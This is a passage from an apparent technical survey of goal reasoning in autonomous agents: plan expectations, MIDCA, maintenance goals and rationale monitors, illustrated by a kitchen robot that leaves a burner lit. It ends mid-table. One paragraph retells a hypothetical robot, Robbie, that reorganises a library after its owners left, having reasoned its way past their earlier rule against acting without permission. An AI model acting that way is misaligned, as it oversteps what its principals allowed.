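Situation A has a "no" in every row because each of the five final sets is part of sₙ, the state that the plan predicts. If the world turns out exactly as predicted, the observed state s equals sₙ, so every expected fact is present and d = x \ s = ∅ for every kind of expectation x. For state expectations, there are no unexpected extra facts either. Any danger in sₙ, whether from a burner or something else, therefore passes the check, however bad it is.

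Better sensing therefore would not solve the problem, because a robot that saw the stove perfectly and checked it ten times a second would only confirm that the burner was lit as expected.

A better model of the world can even reduce what the robot detects. An empty pan on a lit burner will eventually scorch. If the robot uses state expectations and its model doesn't include scorching, it will detect a discrepancy when the pan scorches and start looking for an explanation. Once its designers improve the model to predict scorching, the scorched pan matches the expected state and the robot has no discrepancy to explain.

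Checking a plan's expectations gives no independent protection against something the designers forgot to mention, because the planner and the monitor work from the same description of the task. Expectations are there to reveal when the world departs from the model, so if the model predicts a scorched pan, the planner should have chosen another plan. But the planner can reject a plan that scorches the pan only if something, such as a goal or a penalty, marks scorching as bad. If nothing does, the planner accepts the plan and the monitor then accepts the result.

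Muñoz-Avila and colleagues present expectations partly as a contribution to safety. They worry that increasingly sophisticated systems may act against their designers' intent. Expectations can show that an agent is departing from its plan, for example because it is stuck in mud or has a mechanical fault. But in situation A, the robot follows its plan perfectly, and the plan itself departs from what people want.

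The robot therefore needs some knowledge that doesn't come from the plan. Dannenhauer and colleagues distinguish expectations tied to a plan from domain-specific monitoring, in which the agent watches particular variables and can form a new goal at any time, depending on their values. A designer could have the robot watch for a lit burner with no food on it, whatever plan it has just finished. A standing goal to keep the stove safe would have a similar effect.

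Another source of knowledge is an ontology, a set of rules about the objects in the world from which the agent can infer facts that it doesn't observe directly. In a strategy game that Muñoz-Avila and colleagues use as an example, a player controls a region if it has units there and its opponent has none. An agent that planned to act in a region under its control can then detect a discrepancy when enemy units appear, even though its own units are still in place. In the kitchen, a rule could define a stove as unsafe if a burner is lit and a towel is on it, two facts that are harmless separately. But the rule would cause a discrepancy only if the robot also expected the stove to be safe, and a designer would have to add that expectation because none of the actions in the soup plan creates it.

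### Numeric bounds

The soup example is difficult partly because hot(soup) is either true or false, whereas real soup cools gradually. Agents that deal with quantities such as speed or fuel have a related problem, because they almost never observe exactly the number they predicted.

Wilson, McMahon and Aha addressed this in 2014 with PHOBOS, a system for an autonomous underwater vehicle. As Dannenhauer and colleagues describe it, PHOBOS predicts lower and upper bounds for each continuous variable, and small variations within the bounds don't trigger goal reasoning. Precise predictions of the vehicle's complex motion would have produced many false discrepancies.

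Reifsnyder and Muñoz-Avila's 2019 paper extends bounds to the other kinds of expectation. In their example, a rover starts with 10 units of fuel and uses between 0.9 and 1.1 on each move. Its informed expectation is between 7.8 and 8.2 units after two moves, and between 6.7 and 7.3 after three. The regression expectation after the third move is only that at least 1.1 units remain, enough for the one move left in the plan. If the gauge then reads 5, the rover can still finish, but it has used far more fuel than expected and may be damaged. An agent using regression would ignore the excess fuel use, and in a simulation of the task such agents used the most fuel.

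For this reason, the numeric version of Goldilocks keeps the informed and regression bounds as a pair. The original method of regressing from the informed values doesn't work for numbers, because undoing each change returns the values the agent started with.

Muñoz-Avila and colleagues classify PHOBOS's bounds as state expectations, while the paper on numeric expectations classifies them as informed expectations. Informed expectations leave out quantities that no action changes, such as the temperature of the kitchen, so an agent would need state expectations to detect that the room was heating up.

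Bounds solve situation D if a person puts a wide enough range in the goal. Suppose the robot heats the soup to between 70 and 80°C, and the goal is a temperature between 45 and 80°C. With regression, the final expectation is the goal, so the robot would do nothing until the soup fell below 45°C. With informed expectations, the bounds would stay at 70 to 80°C because no later action changes the temperature, and the robot would raise the alarm within minutes.

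The robot could also use bounds to detect the lit burner indirectly. Suppose it can read the gas meter and, in its model, heating the soup uses 20 to 30 litres of gas. After the plan ends, the informed expectation for total gas use stays at 20 to 30 litres. Because the burner is still lit, the reading eventually passes 30, and the robot detects a discrepancy that it can trace to the flame.

This is useful, but it works only because the model wrongly counts just the gas used for cooking and omits what a lit burner goes on using afterwards. If the designers corrected the model, the expected reading would rise along with the real one and the discrepancy would disappear. A limit on total gas use would be more reliable, but it depends on a judgement about how much gas the robot ought to use, which again comes from outside the plan.

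### Effects that take time

The methods so far treat each action as a single step, but many real actions take time and overlap. A camera, for example, may still be turning when it starts to zoom out. Muñoz-Avila and colleagues listed this as an open problem in 2019. It was unclear what an agent should expect at each point if, say, an engine has to cool for five minutes and the agent must start removing a clamp during the last minute.

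*Monitoring GDA Agent's Expectations Generated from Durative Effects* (Reifsnyder and Muñoz-Avila, 2021) addresses much of this by making the expectation depend on time instead of on the last action. The expectation is written X(π, t), where t is the time since the plan π began. To compute informed expectations, the agent applies each action's effect on a quantity as a function of time while the action runs, then keeps the total change after it ends. For example, if a rover with 10 units of fuel drives north for two units of time, it should have between 8.9 and 9.1 units left after one unit of time and between 7.8 and 8.2 after two, so it can detect a fault halfway through the move.

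Regression again works backwards, this time from the first moment after the plan ends. Reifsnyder and Muñoz-Avila prove that if the regression expectation holds at time t, the rest of the plan will achieve the goal. The proof assumes, as planning models usually do, that nothing interferes from t on. It also assumes that the state stays unchanged after the plan is complete.

That assumption brings back the soup example's original problem. The method can describe the soup getting hotter while the robot heats it, but not cooling afterward, when no action is in progress. Once the robot has finished, the regression expectation is the fixed goal, and the informed expectation is whatever the last action left behind.

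A designer can get around this by extending the plan with a timed action, such as "attend the table", that lasts 20 minutes and has a cooling curve for the soup as its effect. During those 20 minutes, soup that cooled at the normal rate would match the expectation. A robot using informed expectations would also detect a fallen bowl, since on-table(bowl) would still be among its expectations.

Timed effects can also cover the burner. If heating is modeled as an action that lights the burner at the start and puts it out ten minutes later, the robot will expect the burner to be off at the end and will detect a discrepancy if it is still lit. This works only if the designer remembered to include turning off the burner in the action. In that case the robot would normally have turned it off anyway, so the expectation is a backup in case the switch fails.

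Their second experiment comes closest to a pure watching task. A camera has to keep a moving object in view, zoomed in as far as possible. No state completes this task, so they replaced the goal with a reward function. Damage sometimes made the camera use more energy until the agent noticed and repaired it. Agents using each kind of expectation followed the object and differed only in how much energy they used. The regression agent used the most because it checked only whether it could take its next actions, and the Goldilocks agent used the least.

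The camera agent keeps acting, so it can always compute an expectation from a recent action. The soup robot could do this only while "attend the table" lasted. If a towel landed on the burner in minute 21, the robot would have only the fixed sets in the table above, assuming it was still checking them.

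## Looking for new problems once every goal is met

Whether the robot is still checking in minute 21 depends on what its control loop does once the goal holds. In the algorithm that Dannenhauer and colleagues published in 2020, the agent makes sure that its goal really holds and then stops. In MIDCA, an agent architecture that Dannenhauer, Muñoz-Avila and Cox also worked on, the agent drops the goal but keeps observing the world and may find a reason to adopt another goal.

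### One last look

The 2020 algorithm is for agents that can see only part of their surroundings. Such an agent keeps an internal state, which records the facts it has observed or brought about. Some of these facts may have since become false, and the agent has to check them with a sensing action, which may use resources.

Every pass through the algorithm starts with a termination test:

1. The agent searches its list of goals for any that hold in its internal state. If it finds none, it carries on acting.
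2. If it finds some, it takes a sensing action for each fact in those goals. If all the facts also hold in the world, the algorithm returns and the run is over. If any fact is false, the agent carries on acting.

In the example of the doused fire that restarts, suppose the agent also has to turn on a beacon some distance away. Its internal state still lists the fire as out, so when the beacon comes on, both goals seem to be met. The sensing actions reveal the flames, and the agent keeps working. When Dannenhauer and colleagues disabled this check, agents using immediate expectations usually finished without achieving their goals.

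The test therefore prevents an agent from stopping because of an outdated belief, by comparing belief with reality once, when the agent is about to stop. The soup robot would sense that the soup was hot and in the bowl, and that the bowl was on the table, and the run would end. It wouldn't need to look at the stove, because lit(burner) isn't part of the goal and each extra look may use resources.

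Read literally, the test also ends the run when only some of the agent's goals are met. This suited the simulated world that Dannenhauer and colleagues used, where the goals were alternative ways of making a signal, such as turning on enough beacons or lighting enough flares. But if a robot paused serving soup to move a towel away from the stove, the run would end once the towel was moved, before the robot had served the soup.

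### A goal from the final state

In the 2013 workshop volume that Aha edited, Cox used the term "goal-following" for an agent that accepts a goal, plans for it and achieves it. He asked whether such an agent then halts or waits for instructions. In his view, neither amounts to full autonomy.

The formal model behind MIDCA (the Metacognitive Integrated Dual-Cycle Architecture) allows the agent to do something else. Alongside the state-transition function γ, the model has an interpretation function, β, which takes a state and the agent's current goal and returns a goal:

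β(s, g) → g′

The new goal can be the same as the old one. A chess player usually keeps the goal of checkmate, for example, but might switch to playing for a draw after a series of bad opening moves. The input goal can also be empty, written ∅.

| Input | When | What β can return |
|---|---|---|
| β(s₀, ∅) | before the agent has a goal | a first goal, perhaps inferred from a spoken request |
| β(s, g) | during a plan | the same goal or a different one |
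| β(s_g, ∅) | in the final state s_g, once the goal holds and no goal is left | a new goal, or nothing |

The agent applies β after every action. If it starts in state s₀ with goal g₀ and a plan π₀ of n actions, one step goes as follows:

1. The agent carries out the first action, a₁, and reaches s₁ = γ(s₀, a₁).
2. It interprets the new state, which gives g₁ = β(s₁, g₀).
3. It updates the rest of its plan, π₁ = φ(s₁, g₁, π₀[2..n]), where φ is a function that replans if necessary.

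Classical planning is the special case in which β only passes on the user's goal. It returns that goal in s₀ and afterwards returns whatever goal it receives, so the interpretation step changes nothing. If every action works as predicted, the plan doesn't change either, and the only remaining condition is the one for a solution in classical planning, g ⊆ γ(s₀, π). This β also returns nothing when it receives nothing, so β(s_g, ∅) = ∅ and the agent has no more work to do.

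A classical planning problem is a triple (Σ, s₀, g), where g is the goal. The simplest goal-reasoning problem is the pair (Σ, s₀), with no goal supplied, so the agent has to work out for itself whether anything in the initial state s₀ needs changing.

β has an advantage over the expectations in the previous section because it takes the state itself as input. It can return the goal of an unlit burner even if the plan predicted s_g in every detail.

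However, the definition doesn't determine which goal β should return. A function that returned ∅ for every kitchen would satisfy it, and so would one that returned a needless goal, such as repainting the ceiling, after each meal. β therefore has to contain all the knowledge about what counts as a problem.

The robot could find the lit burner by interpreting s_g once, but in situation C the towel arrives later, so the robot would have to apply β to each new state. Because β takes only the current state, it can't distinguish a burner lit a minute ago from one that has been on for an hour, unless the state includes when it was lit.

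### Agents that are meant to keep going

The 2007 paper by Cox that most directly influenced GDA, *Perpetual Self-Aware Cognitive Agents*, is about an agent called INTRO. In the abstract, Cox argues that to operate continuously and independently, an agent has to combine planning, understanding and learning with the ability to monitor its own reasoning. An earlier paper of the same title (Cox, 2005) describes how INTRO works and gives a small demonstration.

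INTRO joins a planner to Meta-AQUA, a program for understanding stories. Meta-AQUA takes in a series of events and looks for connections between them. When it detects something odd or interesting, it searches for an explanation. Meta-AQUA originally used these explanations to improve its own knowledge, but INTRO uses them to create goals for the planner.

The setting is Wumpus World, a textbook game in which an agent looks for gold in a cave while avoiding pits and a monster, the wumpus. Cox reduced the cave to a corridor of four squares, with the agent at one end and the wumpus and the gold at the other. He also made the wumpus harmless: it screams because it is hungry, not because an arrow has killed it as in the usual game, and the agent can feed it.

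Meta-AQUA finds nothing interesting in the agent's moves as the agent walks down the corridor. Then the wumpus screams. Meta-AQUA is built to treat loud noises as interesting, so it searches for an explanation and retrieves a stored pattern in which hunger causes screaming. INTRO negates this cause to form the goal that the wumpus not be hungry, and passes that goal to the planner. The planner produces a plan that includes feeding the wumpus. After INTRO carries out the plan, the wumpus does not scream again.

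INTRO started with no goal of feeding anything, so it did derive that goal from its interpretation of events. But Cox calls the example rather contrived and leaves open whether the method would scale. The program was built on the assumption that the world needed changing, and it had no way to allow for errors in its own knowledge. A kitchen robot built on the same assumption might turn off a burner that a guest had just lit to make tea.

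The demonstration also involved very little observation. In INTRO, a translation routine converted the planner's representation of each event into one that Meta-AQUA could read. The system didn't use the output of the Wumpus World simulator. The demonstration is therefore better evidence that an agent can turn an explanation into a goal than that it can stay alert.

MIDCA comes closer to continued watching, because its main loop doesn't depend on having a plan. Each cycle has six phases:

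- **Perceive** records the state of the world.
- **Interpret** looks for anomalies, explains them and generates goals. This is the phase that corresponds to β.
- **Evaluate** drops any goal that now holds.
- **Intend** commits to a goal from those that remain.
- **Plan** finds actions for that goal.
- **Act** carries out the next action.

A second, less developed loop monitors the agent's reasoning in a similar way. For example, it can replace a planner that fails to return a plan.

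*MIDCA, Version 1.4*, the user manual by Dannenhauer, Brown and colleagues, gives an example in which a chicken named Clucky has to cross a road. In the first cycle, the user types in the goal during the Interpret phase, and MIDCA makes a one-action plan and carries it out. In the second cycle, MIDCA perceives that Clucky is on the left side of the road, and the Evaluate phase removes the goal. The agenda is now empty, but the program continues to the next cycle, where MIDCA observes the road again and can generate another goal.

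An early version of MIDCA worked the same way. *Goal-Driven Autonomy for Cognitive Systems* (Paisner, Cox and colleagues, 2014) describes an agent that, once it has achieved its goal and has no new one, takes no action until a new goal appears, but still perceives and interprets the world in every cycle. The soup robot needs this control structure. In the chicken example, though, the agent gets its goal by prompting the user, so a chicken-crossing robot would watch the road indefinitely without responding to the traffic.

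### Towers, fires and an arsonist

Paisner and colleagues gave MIDCA a more demanding task. The agent builds houses by stacking square blocks and putting a triangular roof on top, while a hidden arsonist sets blocks on fire. The agent can put out a burning block, or it can find and imprison the arsonist, which prevents further fires.

The experiment compared three ways of generating goals. In the baseline, the agent worked through a fixed list of building goals and ignored the fires. In another, it used decision trees learned from states labelled with suitable goals. The tree for fires needed only four training examples. It gave the agent the goal of putting out any burning block, and this took priority over building.

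In the GDA condition, the agent has the same learned rules and also XPLAIN, an explanation system built on Meta-AQUA. XPLAIN treats a burning block as a violent event and therefore as interesting. It retrieves a stored explanation in which an arsonist lights a block, the block heats up, and heat, oxygen and fuel make it burn. The agent could prevent the fire by removing either the arsonist or his means of lighting it. It chooses the arsonist and adopts the goal of catching him.

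The first report of the experiment, in the 2013 workshop volume that Aha edited, gives results for runs of 1,000 steps. At each step, there was a 0.4 probability of a new fire until the arsonist was caught. The agent earned a point for every block in a completed tower that wasn't on fire at the time.

| Source of goals | Response to fire | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed list from the user | none | about 238 |
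| Learned rules | puts out each fire | 367 |
| Learned rules and explanation (GDA) | catches the arsonist | 584 |

The baseline score is calculated from the percentages in the report, which describes the GDA score as 245.4% better than the baseline. The GDA score is actually 245.4% *of* the baseline, or about 145% better. The baseline agent completed the most towers, but most of them were burning. The GDA agent completed almost as many, and hardly any of its blocks burned. It scored 2 for the entire run on a measure that adds one for each burning block at each step.

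Most of the gap between the learned rules and GDA is probably due to the time spent putting out fires. With a 0.4 chance of fire at each step, an agent that puts out every fire spends roughly 400 of its 1,000 actions doing so, which leaves 600 for building. Sixty percent of the GDA agent's score is 350, close to the rule-based agent's 367. The rule-based agent may have scored slightly above 350 because the simulator put out all remaining fires whenever the agent finished a tower.

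If this is right, the learned rules should become less useful as fires become more frequent. That happened in a later version of the experiment, where the probability of fire ranged from 0 to 0.9. As it rose, the rule-based agent had less time to build, so its score fell towards that of the agent that ignored fires. The GDA agent's score stayed near perfect because it had to deal with the arsonist only once.

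The experiment supports looking for the cause of a recurring problem, but it made the cause easy to find. The designers wrote the arsonist explanation by hand, and it was correct. If faulty wiring had caused the fires, the same agent would still have looked for an arsonist. MIDCA could also observe the blocks perfectly, though it couldn't see the arsonist's actions.

The experiment also does not test what an agent does after its work is finished, because the agent starts another tower as soon as it completes one. The learned rules do generate a goal from a state in which the previous goal holds, as β(s_g, ∅) allows, but when there is no fire, that goal is the next step in building. Completing a tower also puts out every fire, so the agent never has to notice that a house it has already finished is burning down.

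This case parallels that of the arsonist in situation A. If the robot only turned off the burner whenever it found it lit, it would have to do so after every meal. By asking why the burner was lit, it could trace the problem to its own recipe, which turns the burner on but never off. Adding the missing finishing step would solve the problem for future meals. But to ask why, the robot would first have to regard the lit burner as a problem.

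### Recognising a problem without a plan

When no plan is running, β needs another basis for distinguishing problems from normal states. Existing agents use learned rules, built-in interests and drives, or variables that a designer has chosen for them to monitor.

**Learned rules.** The rules in the tower experiment need no plan because they respond to the current state. A similar rule could handle situation A. After the robot has served the soup, the burner is lit and the pan is empty, which doesn't happen during cooking. A person could label such states with the goal of an unlit burner. The training examples would also have to include lit burners with food on them, labeled as needing no response. Otherwise the robot might learn to put out every lit burner, including one it was using to cook.

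For situation C, someone would have to provide examples of a towel on a lit burner. How far the learned rule generalised would depend on the facts in the robot's description of the kitchen. If they included "flammable", the rule might also cover a newspaper, but it couldn't if the only relevant fact was towel-away(burner). MIDCA's decision trees don't adapt by themselves, and Paisner and colleagues note that even a minor change in the world requires new examples and a new tree.

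MIDCA can also learn what is normal without labels. A statistical detector counts how often each kind of fact appears in the agent's observations and raises an alarm if the pattern changes significantly. The agent thus expects the kitchen to keep looking the way it usually does. Because this expectation comes from past observation instead of the plan, a burner that stayed on for three hours could violate it even though the plan predicted a lit burner. But the detector might take a long time to respond, and in a household where people often left the stove on, it would learn that this was normal. A single misplaced towel might not change the counts enough to trigger the alarm.

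**Built-in interests.** INTRO and the GDA version of MIDCA treat loud noises and violence, including burning, as interesting whatever the agent is doing. This interest would persist after a plan ends, but it would be of little use in situation A, because a lit burner is quiet and is normal on a stove. In situation C it would probably alert the robot when the towel caught fire or the smoke alarm went off. By then the robot would have to fight a fire that it could have prevented a few seconds earlier by moving the towel.

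A drive is a lasting need that produces goals whenever it isn't satisfied. In a survey of goal reasoning, Vattam, Klenk, Molineaux and Aha describe several agents with drives or motivations. MADBot, a simulated rover, adopts the goal of recharging when its battery falls below 50%. Dora, a mobile robot, is motivated to explore space and find out what rooms are for, and generates a new goal each time it detects another room. M-ARTUE replaces the hand-written rules for particular situations in its predecessor, ARTUE, with general measures of the agent's internal and external needs.

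Liu and Schubert (2015), in *Toward Self-Motivated, Cognitive, Continually Planning Agents*, use rewards for a similar purpose. Their agents live in simulated worlds and plan continually to maximise long-term reward, so they still have a reason to act after achieving any one goal.

A drive keeps an agent active but doesn't necessarily make it vigilant. *A Broad Vision for Intelligent Behavior* (Perlis, Cox and colleagues, 2013) describes a hypothetical robot, Robbie, that runs for years and has a built-in drive to acquire knowledge. Its owners send it to fetch a book, but call off the task when it can't find the book, which someone has put on the wrong shelf. With nothing else to do, Robbie decides to reorganise the library so that this won't happen again. It remembers that its owners once scolded it for borrowing a book without asking, so it goes back for permission, but they have left.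 Robbie reasons that rearranging books isn't borrowing them, and goes ahead.

Perlis and colleagues intend this as an example of useful initiative, and it may be, but the library's users might then have trouble finding books. A drive for knowledge could also make the soup robot less safe. If it had Dora's kind of curiosity, it would put the bowl on the table and then go to explore the rest of the house, leaving the stove unattended.

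A drive to keep the household safe would be more relevant. In situation A, the need to act could grow the longer the burner stayed lit with nothing on it to cook. In situation C, it could rise sharply as soon as the towel landed. But someone would have to define a measure of safety that includes unattended flames and the distance between flames and cloth. Similarly, an agent that maximises reward has no reason to turn off the burner unless wasted gas or the risk of fire reduces the reward.

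**Monitored variables.** The most direct approach is to have the robot check particular facts, each linked to a goal. Vattam and colleagues observe that agents often use this kind of domain-specific monitoring where the future is hard to predict. The soup robot could check whether a burner is lit with no food on it, which covers situation A, and whether anything flammable is on or beside a lit burner, which covers situation C. These checks would work equally well if a guest had lit the burner and the robot had never cooked anything.

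The robot detects only the hazards on its list, so a list for the stove wouldn't help with an overflowing sink. Designers might have to write less if the robot had general knowledge about places. Vattam and colleagues cite work by Bouguerra, Karlsson and Saffiotti in which a navigating robot expects typical objects in each kind of room, such as a sofa in a living room. By extension, a household robot could expect the burners to be off in any kitchen where nobody is cooking, and towels to be on a rail or in a drawer. The lit burner and the misplaced towel would then both count as discrepancies, although the towel would count as one wherever someone had dropped it.

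Even a complete list would work only while the robot could observe the facts on it. A robot checking for flammable objects would detect the towel in minute 21 if it were still in the kitchen with its camera pointed at the stove.

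## Maintenance goals and goal monitors

An achievement goal is finished as soon as it holds, so a robot needs a maintenance goal if it is to still be checking the stove in minute 21. A maintenance goal is a condition to keep true over a period and restore if it fails. The designer states in advance what must stay true, and the robot compares the world with that condition instead of with its plan's predictions.

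### When the agent may stop

Temporal logic describes how facts change over a sequence of states, so it can express the difference exactly. Let the kitchen's history be an infinite sequence of states, s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. Let g be a fact the robot should bring about, such as on-table(bowl), and let c be a condition it should protect, such as "no burner is lit without food on it".

| Formula | Meaning | What the agent can establish by watching |
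|---|---|---|
| ◇g, "eventually g" | g holds in at least one state | true, as soon as g holds once |
| □c, "always c" | c holds in every state | false, after one violation; never true |
| ◇□g, "eventually always g" | from some state onwards, g holds in every state | neither |
| □◇g, "always eventually g" | whenever g fails, it holds again later | neither |

Under ◇g, the robot can stop once it has put the bowl on the table, because nothing that happens later can make the formula false. If a guest then knocks the bowl off, the robot has still succeeded. Under ◇□g, the robot has to keep watching because it can never be sure that it has succeeded or failed. The bowl could fall at any time, and someone could always put it back.

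A robot doesn't need to guard a bowl of soup forever, so a designer can use the operator U ("until") to specify when it can stop. If g means that the bowl is on the table and r means that the guest has finished eating, ◇(g ∧ (g U r)) requires the bowl to reach the table and stay there until r holds.

A formula like ◇□g doesn't by itself make a planner vigilant. Planners that accept temporal formulas often return a finite plan and treat its last state as repeating forever. ◇□g then holds whenever g holds in the last state, which is the same as the classical planning goal. The robot has something to watch for only if its model lets the world change after the plan ends.

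□c is useful even before that point because it constrains the plan. In the soup plan, the burner has no food on it once the robot pours the soup, so the robot must turn the burner off between heating and pouring to satisfy □c. Adding "not lit(burner)" to the final goal is weaker, since the robot could then turn the burner off at any time after heating the soup.

Some BDI systems (described below) use "always" conditions only to constrain other plans. In *Intention Progression with Temporally Extended Goals*, such a condition has no plan of its own and restricts which other plans are chosen and how they are executed. It could stop the robot from pouring soup while the burner was lit, but it wouldn't send the robot to turn off a burner that a guest had left on.

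Maintaining a condition usually means allowing occasional lapses and correcting them. In *Maintenance Goals of Agents in a Dynamic Environment*, Baral, Eiter and colleagues therefore consider □c (c always holds) too strong, because one lapse makes it permanently false. They also find □◇c (c always holds again eventually) too strong in many situations. If an agent has to keep a customer service inbox empty but requests arrive faster than it can answer them, the inbox is never empty. □◇c is then false even though the agent is doing all it can, just as it would be for an agent that never opens a message.

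Their alternative is k-maintainability: the agent must be able to restore the condition within k steps if the environment doesn't interfere during those steps. For a robot that has to drive to the stove and turn a knob, k might be 2. Baral and colleagues' algorithm produces a control policy, a function from states to actions, so it has no last step. The algorithm runs in polynomial time when the input lists every state. But n true-or-false facts can give 2ⁿ states, and when the input describes states by such facts, as STRIPS does, the problem is EXPTIME-complete.

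### How a committed agent drops its goal

Much of the work on maintenance goals comes from research on belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents, which are programs that explicitly represent their beliefs, their goals, and their intentions, the plans they have committed to. In *Intention is choice with commitment*, Cohen and Levesque (1990) specified when such an agent can drop a goal.

Levesque, Cohen and Nunes (1990), in *On Acting Together*, give the definition in a slightly altered form. An agent has a persistent goal p, held for a reason q, if:

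- it believes that p is false
- it has the goal that p be true at some point (◇p)
- it keeps this goal until it believes that p is true, that p will never be true, or that q no longer holds.

Under the first condition, serving the soup can't be a persistent goal once the robot believes that it has served the soup, so that goal gives the robot no reason to guard the result. If the bowl then fell, serving the soup could become a persistent goal again, but only if the robot had some other reason to check the bowl.

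In Levesque and colleagues' paper on teams, a member who privately discovers that the goal has been achieved takes on a new commitment to make this known to the others. A footnote adds that, more accurately, the others should come to believe that the goal p *had been* true, in case it can become false again. A robot that treated the guest as a teammate would therefore only have to tell the guest that the soup had been served, and it could do so truthfully even if the bowl had since fallen on the floor.

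Sardina and Padgham (2007), in *Goals in the Context of BDI Plan Failure and Planning*, build a similar rule into a programming language, CANPLAN2. They distinguish three levels of commitment. A blindly committed agent drops a goal only when it believes the goal has been achieved, a single-minded agent also drops a goal it believes is impossible, and an open-minded agent also drops a goal when the motivation for it is gone. They want agents to be watchful, meaning that an agent should notice when a goal has succeeded, even by luck, and drop it at once, which makes the robot stop sooner.

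CANPLAN2 does offer a way to start again, through a motivation library of rules that propose a goal when the agent comes to believe something. For example, a cleaning robot that isn't busy can adopt the goal of a clean room when it believes the room is dirty. A similar rule could give the soup robot the goal of turning off a burner with no food on it. But if the designer also copied the "isn't busy" condition, the robot wouldn't adopt that goal while it was doing the washing-up.

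### Reactive and proactive maintenance

A reactive maintenance goal makes an agent restore a condition once it is false, while a proactive one makes the agent act when it predicts that the condition will become false. Later work on both kinds builds on *On proactivity and maintenance goals* (Duff, Harland and Thangarajah, 2006). *An operational semantics for the goal life-cycle in BDI agents* (Harland, Morley and colleagues, 2013) combines them in a six-part definition, maintain(κ, C, R, P, S, F). Its example is the battery of a Mars rover, shown here beside a possible version for the stove.

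| Part | Rover | Stove |
|---|---|---|
| κ, when the goal applies | the rover is online | nobody else is using the stove |
| C, the condition to maintain | battery at 10% or more | no burner is lit without food on it |
| R, the goal after a violation | battery at 30% or more | burner off |
| P, the goal when the agent predicts a violation | battery at 60% or more | burner off |
| S, when the goal has succeeded | never | never |
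| F, when the goal has failed | the battery breaks | the burner control breaks |

If the agent's beliefs B imply that C is false (B ⊨ ¬C), it adopts R. If they lead it to predict that C will be false (B ⊨ π(¬C), where π is a prediction mechanism), it adopts P. R and P are achievement goals, so the agent drops them once it achieves them, but it keeps the maintenance goal. Restoring the rover's battery to 30% instead of the required 10% leaves some margin before the next violation.

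Thangarajah, Harland and colleagues describe a rescue robot that acts early in this way in *On the Life-Cycle of BDI Agent Goals*. The robot has 30 minutes of battery life left and predicts that it will need at least 15 to get back to its search area, so it recharges before going.

Both versions catch situation A. The reactive one responds when the robot pours the soup, because the burner is then lit with nothing on it. With the proactive one, the robot looks ahead in its plan, finds that pouring will leave an empty pan on a lit burner, and turns the burner off before it pours. The robot couldn't detect the hazard using expectations alone, because the plan predicted the lit burner, but it can by comparing that prediction with a condition that didn't come from the plan.

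In the version of the definition used in *Maintenance of Social Commitments in Multiagent Systems*, the agent's designer provides the prediction mechanism. A mechanism that only looks ahead through the robot's plan could not predict that a guest will put down a towel.

How much the difference between reactive and proactive maintenance goals matters depends on how the designer defines C, the condition to be maintained. Suppose C is "nothing in the kitchen is on fire" and a towel lands on a lit burner. A reactive robot would act only once the towel was burning, while a proactive one could move it in time if its model included the fact that cloth burns on a flame. If C is instead "no cloth near a lit burner", the towel violates C as soon as it lands, so a reactive goal is enough because the designer has already predicted the danger.

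Some experimental evidence supports acting early, though it concerns maintaining plans instead of goals. White, Tate and Rovatsos (2017) gave BDI agents knowledge of their own capabilities, so they could anticipate threats to a plan and modify it before it failed. In an environment with random events, these agents achieved more of their goals than equivalent agents that only reacted to failures. The advantage grew as failures became more likely to have debilitating effects. This fits the stove example, where failing to act before the towel catches fire is much worse than a wasted trip across the kitchen. White and colleagues still recommend combining the method with reactive recovery, since some failures come without warning.

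A goal can include clean-up instructions, but they may not run when they are needed. Harland and colleagues distinguish dropping a goal, which simply halts its plans, from aborting it, which first runs a clean-up method written by the designer. For the soup goal, this method could turn off the burner if the guest cancelled the order. If the guest got the soup, the goal would succeed rather than be aborted, so the method would not run and the burner would stay on.

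### Monitoring the reasons for a plan or goal

A maintenance goal is to keep a condition true for its own sake. A monitor can instead watch the facts behind an agent's decision, so that the agent can revise the decision if those facts change.

In *Rationale-Based Monitoring for Planning in Dynamic Environments*, Veloso, Pollack and Cox (1998) attached such monitors to planning decisions. Planning a military operation can take days, and the world may change before the plan is ready. Sensing everything would take too many resources, so the planner records why it made each choice and monitors only the facts on which those choices depend.

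Some of these facts support the current plan. The soup robot would monitor towel-away(burner), for instance, because it can't turn on the burner unless the towel is away. Others concern plans that the planner rejected. If the robot had rejected the microwave because someone was using it, a monitor would detect when the microwave became free. The planner could then add steps, cut unneeded ones, or switch to the other plan. Switching to the microwave would remove the burner from the plan.

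In one experiment, Veloso and colleagues gave a planner problems that needed up to 30 different operators, and changed the world during planning so that a shorter solution became available. The monitors let the planner switch to it and finish sooner. They saved less time when the change came after 20 planning steps than after 10, since the planner had already done more of the work. In other tests, the planner without monitors produced plans that no longer worked. These were all small feasibility demonstrations, and Veloso and colleagues had not yet worked out how the planner should decide which changes to respond to.

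The sensing happens inside the planning loop, which ends when the goal holds in the planner's current state, so none of the monitors would help after the soup is on the table. Zohreh Dannenhauer and Cox later connected rationale-based monitors to an agent's perception so that the agent would notice changes that affect its goals as well as its plans.

In situation C, the towel mattered because the robot was about to light the burner, and it matters for as long as the burner stays lit. If the monitor on towel-away(burner) were extended until the flame went out, instead of ending when the planner finished, it would detect the towel in minute 21.

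Goals also have reasons, particularly when the agent formulated them itself. *Explanation-based Goal Monitors for Autonomous Agents* (Dannenhauer, Molineaux and Cox, 2019) adds monitors to a GDA agent in the video game Minecraft. The agent controls a character called Steve, who is gathering wood when his health falls below the expected level. The agent can't see the cause, so it uses DiscoverHistory to form two hypotheses, that a skeleton archer shot Steve or that he set off an arrow trap. It then formulates a goal for each hypothesis, to remove the skeleton and to disarm the trap.

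The agent pursues one goal while monitoring the facts behind both goals. If it observes the trap, it switches to the goal of disarming it. If it comes to believe there is no skeleton, it drops the goal of removing one and takes up the next goal. When it has ruled out every hypothesis, it abandons the whole effort and can go back to the wood.

The experiment compared this agent with a GDA agent that explained surprises but didn't monitor its reasons, and with a planner that ignored both threats. Each problem had seven trees, five skeletons and between zero and six traps on a ten-by-ten grid, and the score was the number of trees harvested in three lives. Dannenhauer, Molineaux and Cox ran 50 problems at each level of difficulty. Without traps, the two GDA agents did about equally well, because both correctly blamed a skeleton first. With more traps, the agent with monitors did better. The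 GDA agent without them kept hunting for a skeleton and often died before it reached the real problem. At six traps, it did slightly worse than the planner.

That last result illustrates a general risk of GDA, which is that an agent that acts on a wrong explanation and never checks it can do worse than one that carries on with its task. In situation B, a robot that had adopted the goal of cleaning the floor could use a goal monitor to drop the goal when it saw a clean floor and a guest holding the bowl. But a goal monitor starts with a discrepancy and has no use once the agent drops the goal, so it can't make a robot look at a stove that matches its expectations.

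### The four situations

The table shows whether each mechanism would prompt the robot to respond, assuming that it can sense everything in the kitchen.

| Mechanism | When it ends | A: burner still lit | B: bowl knocked off | C: towel on burner | D: soup cools |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
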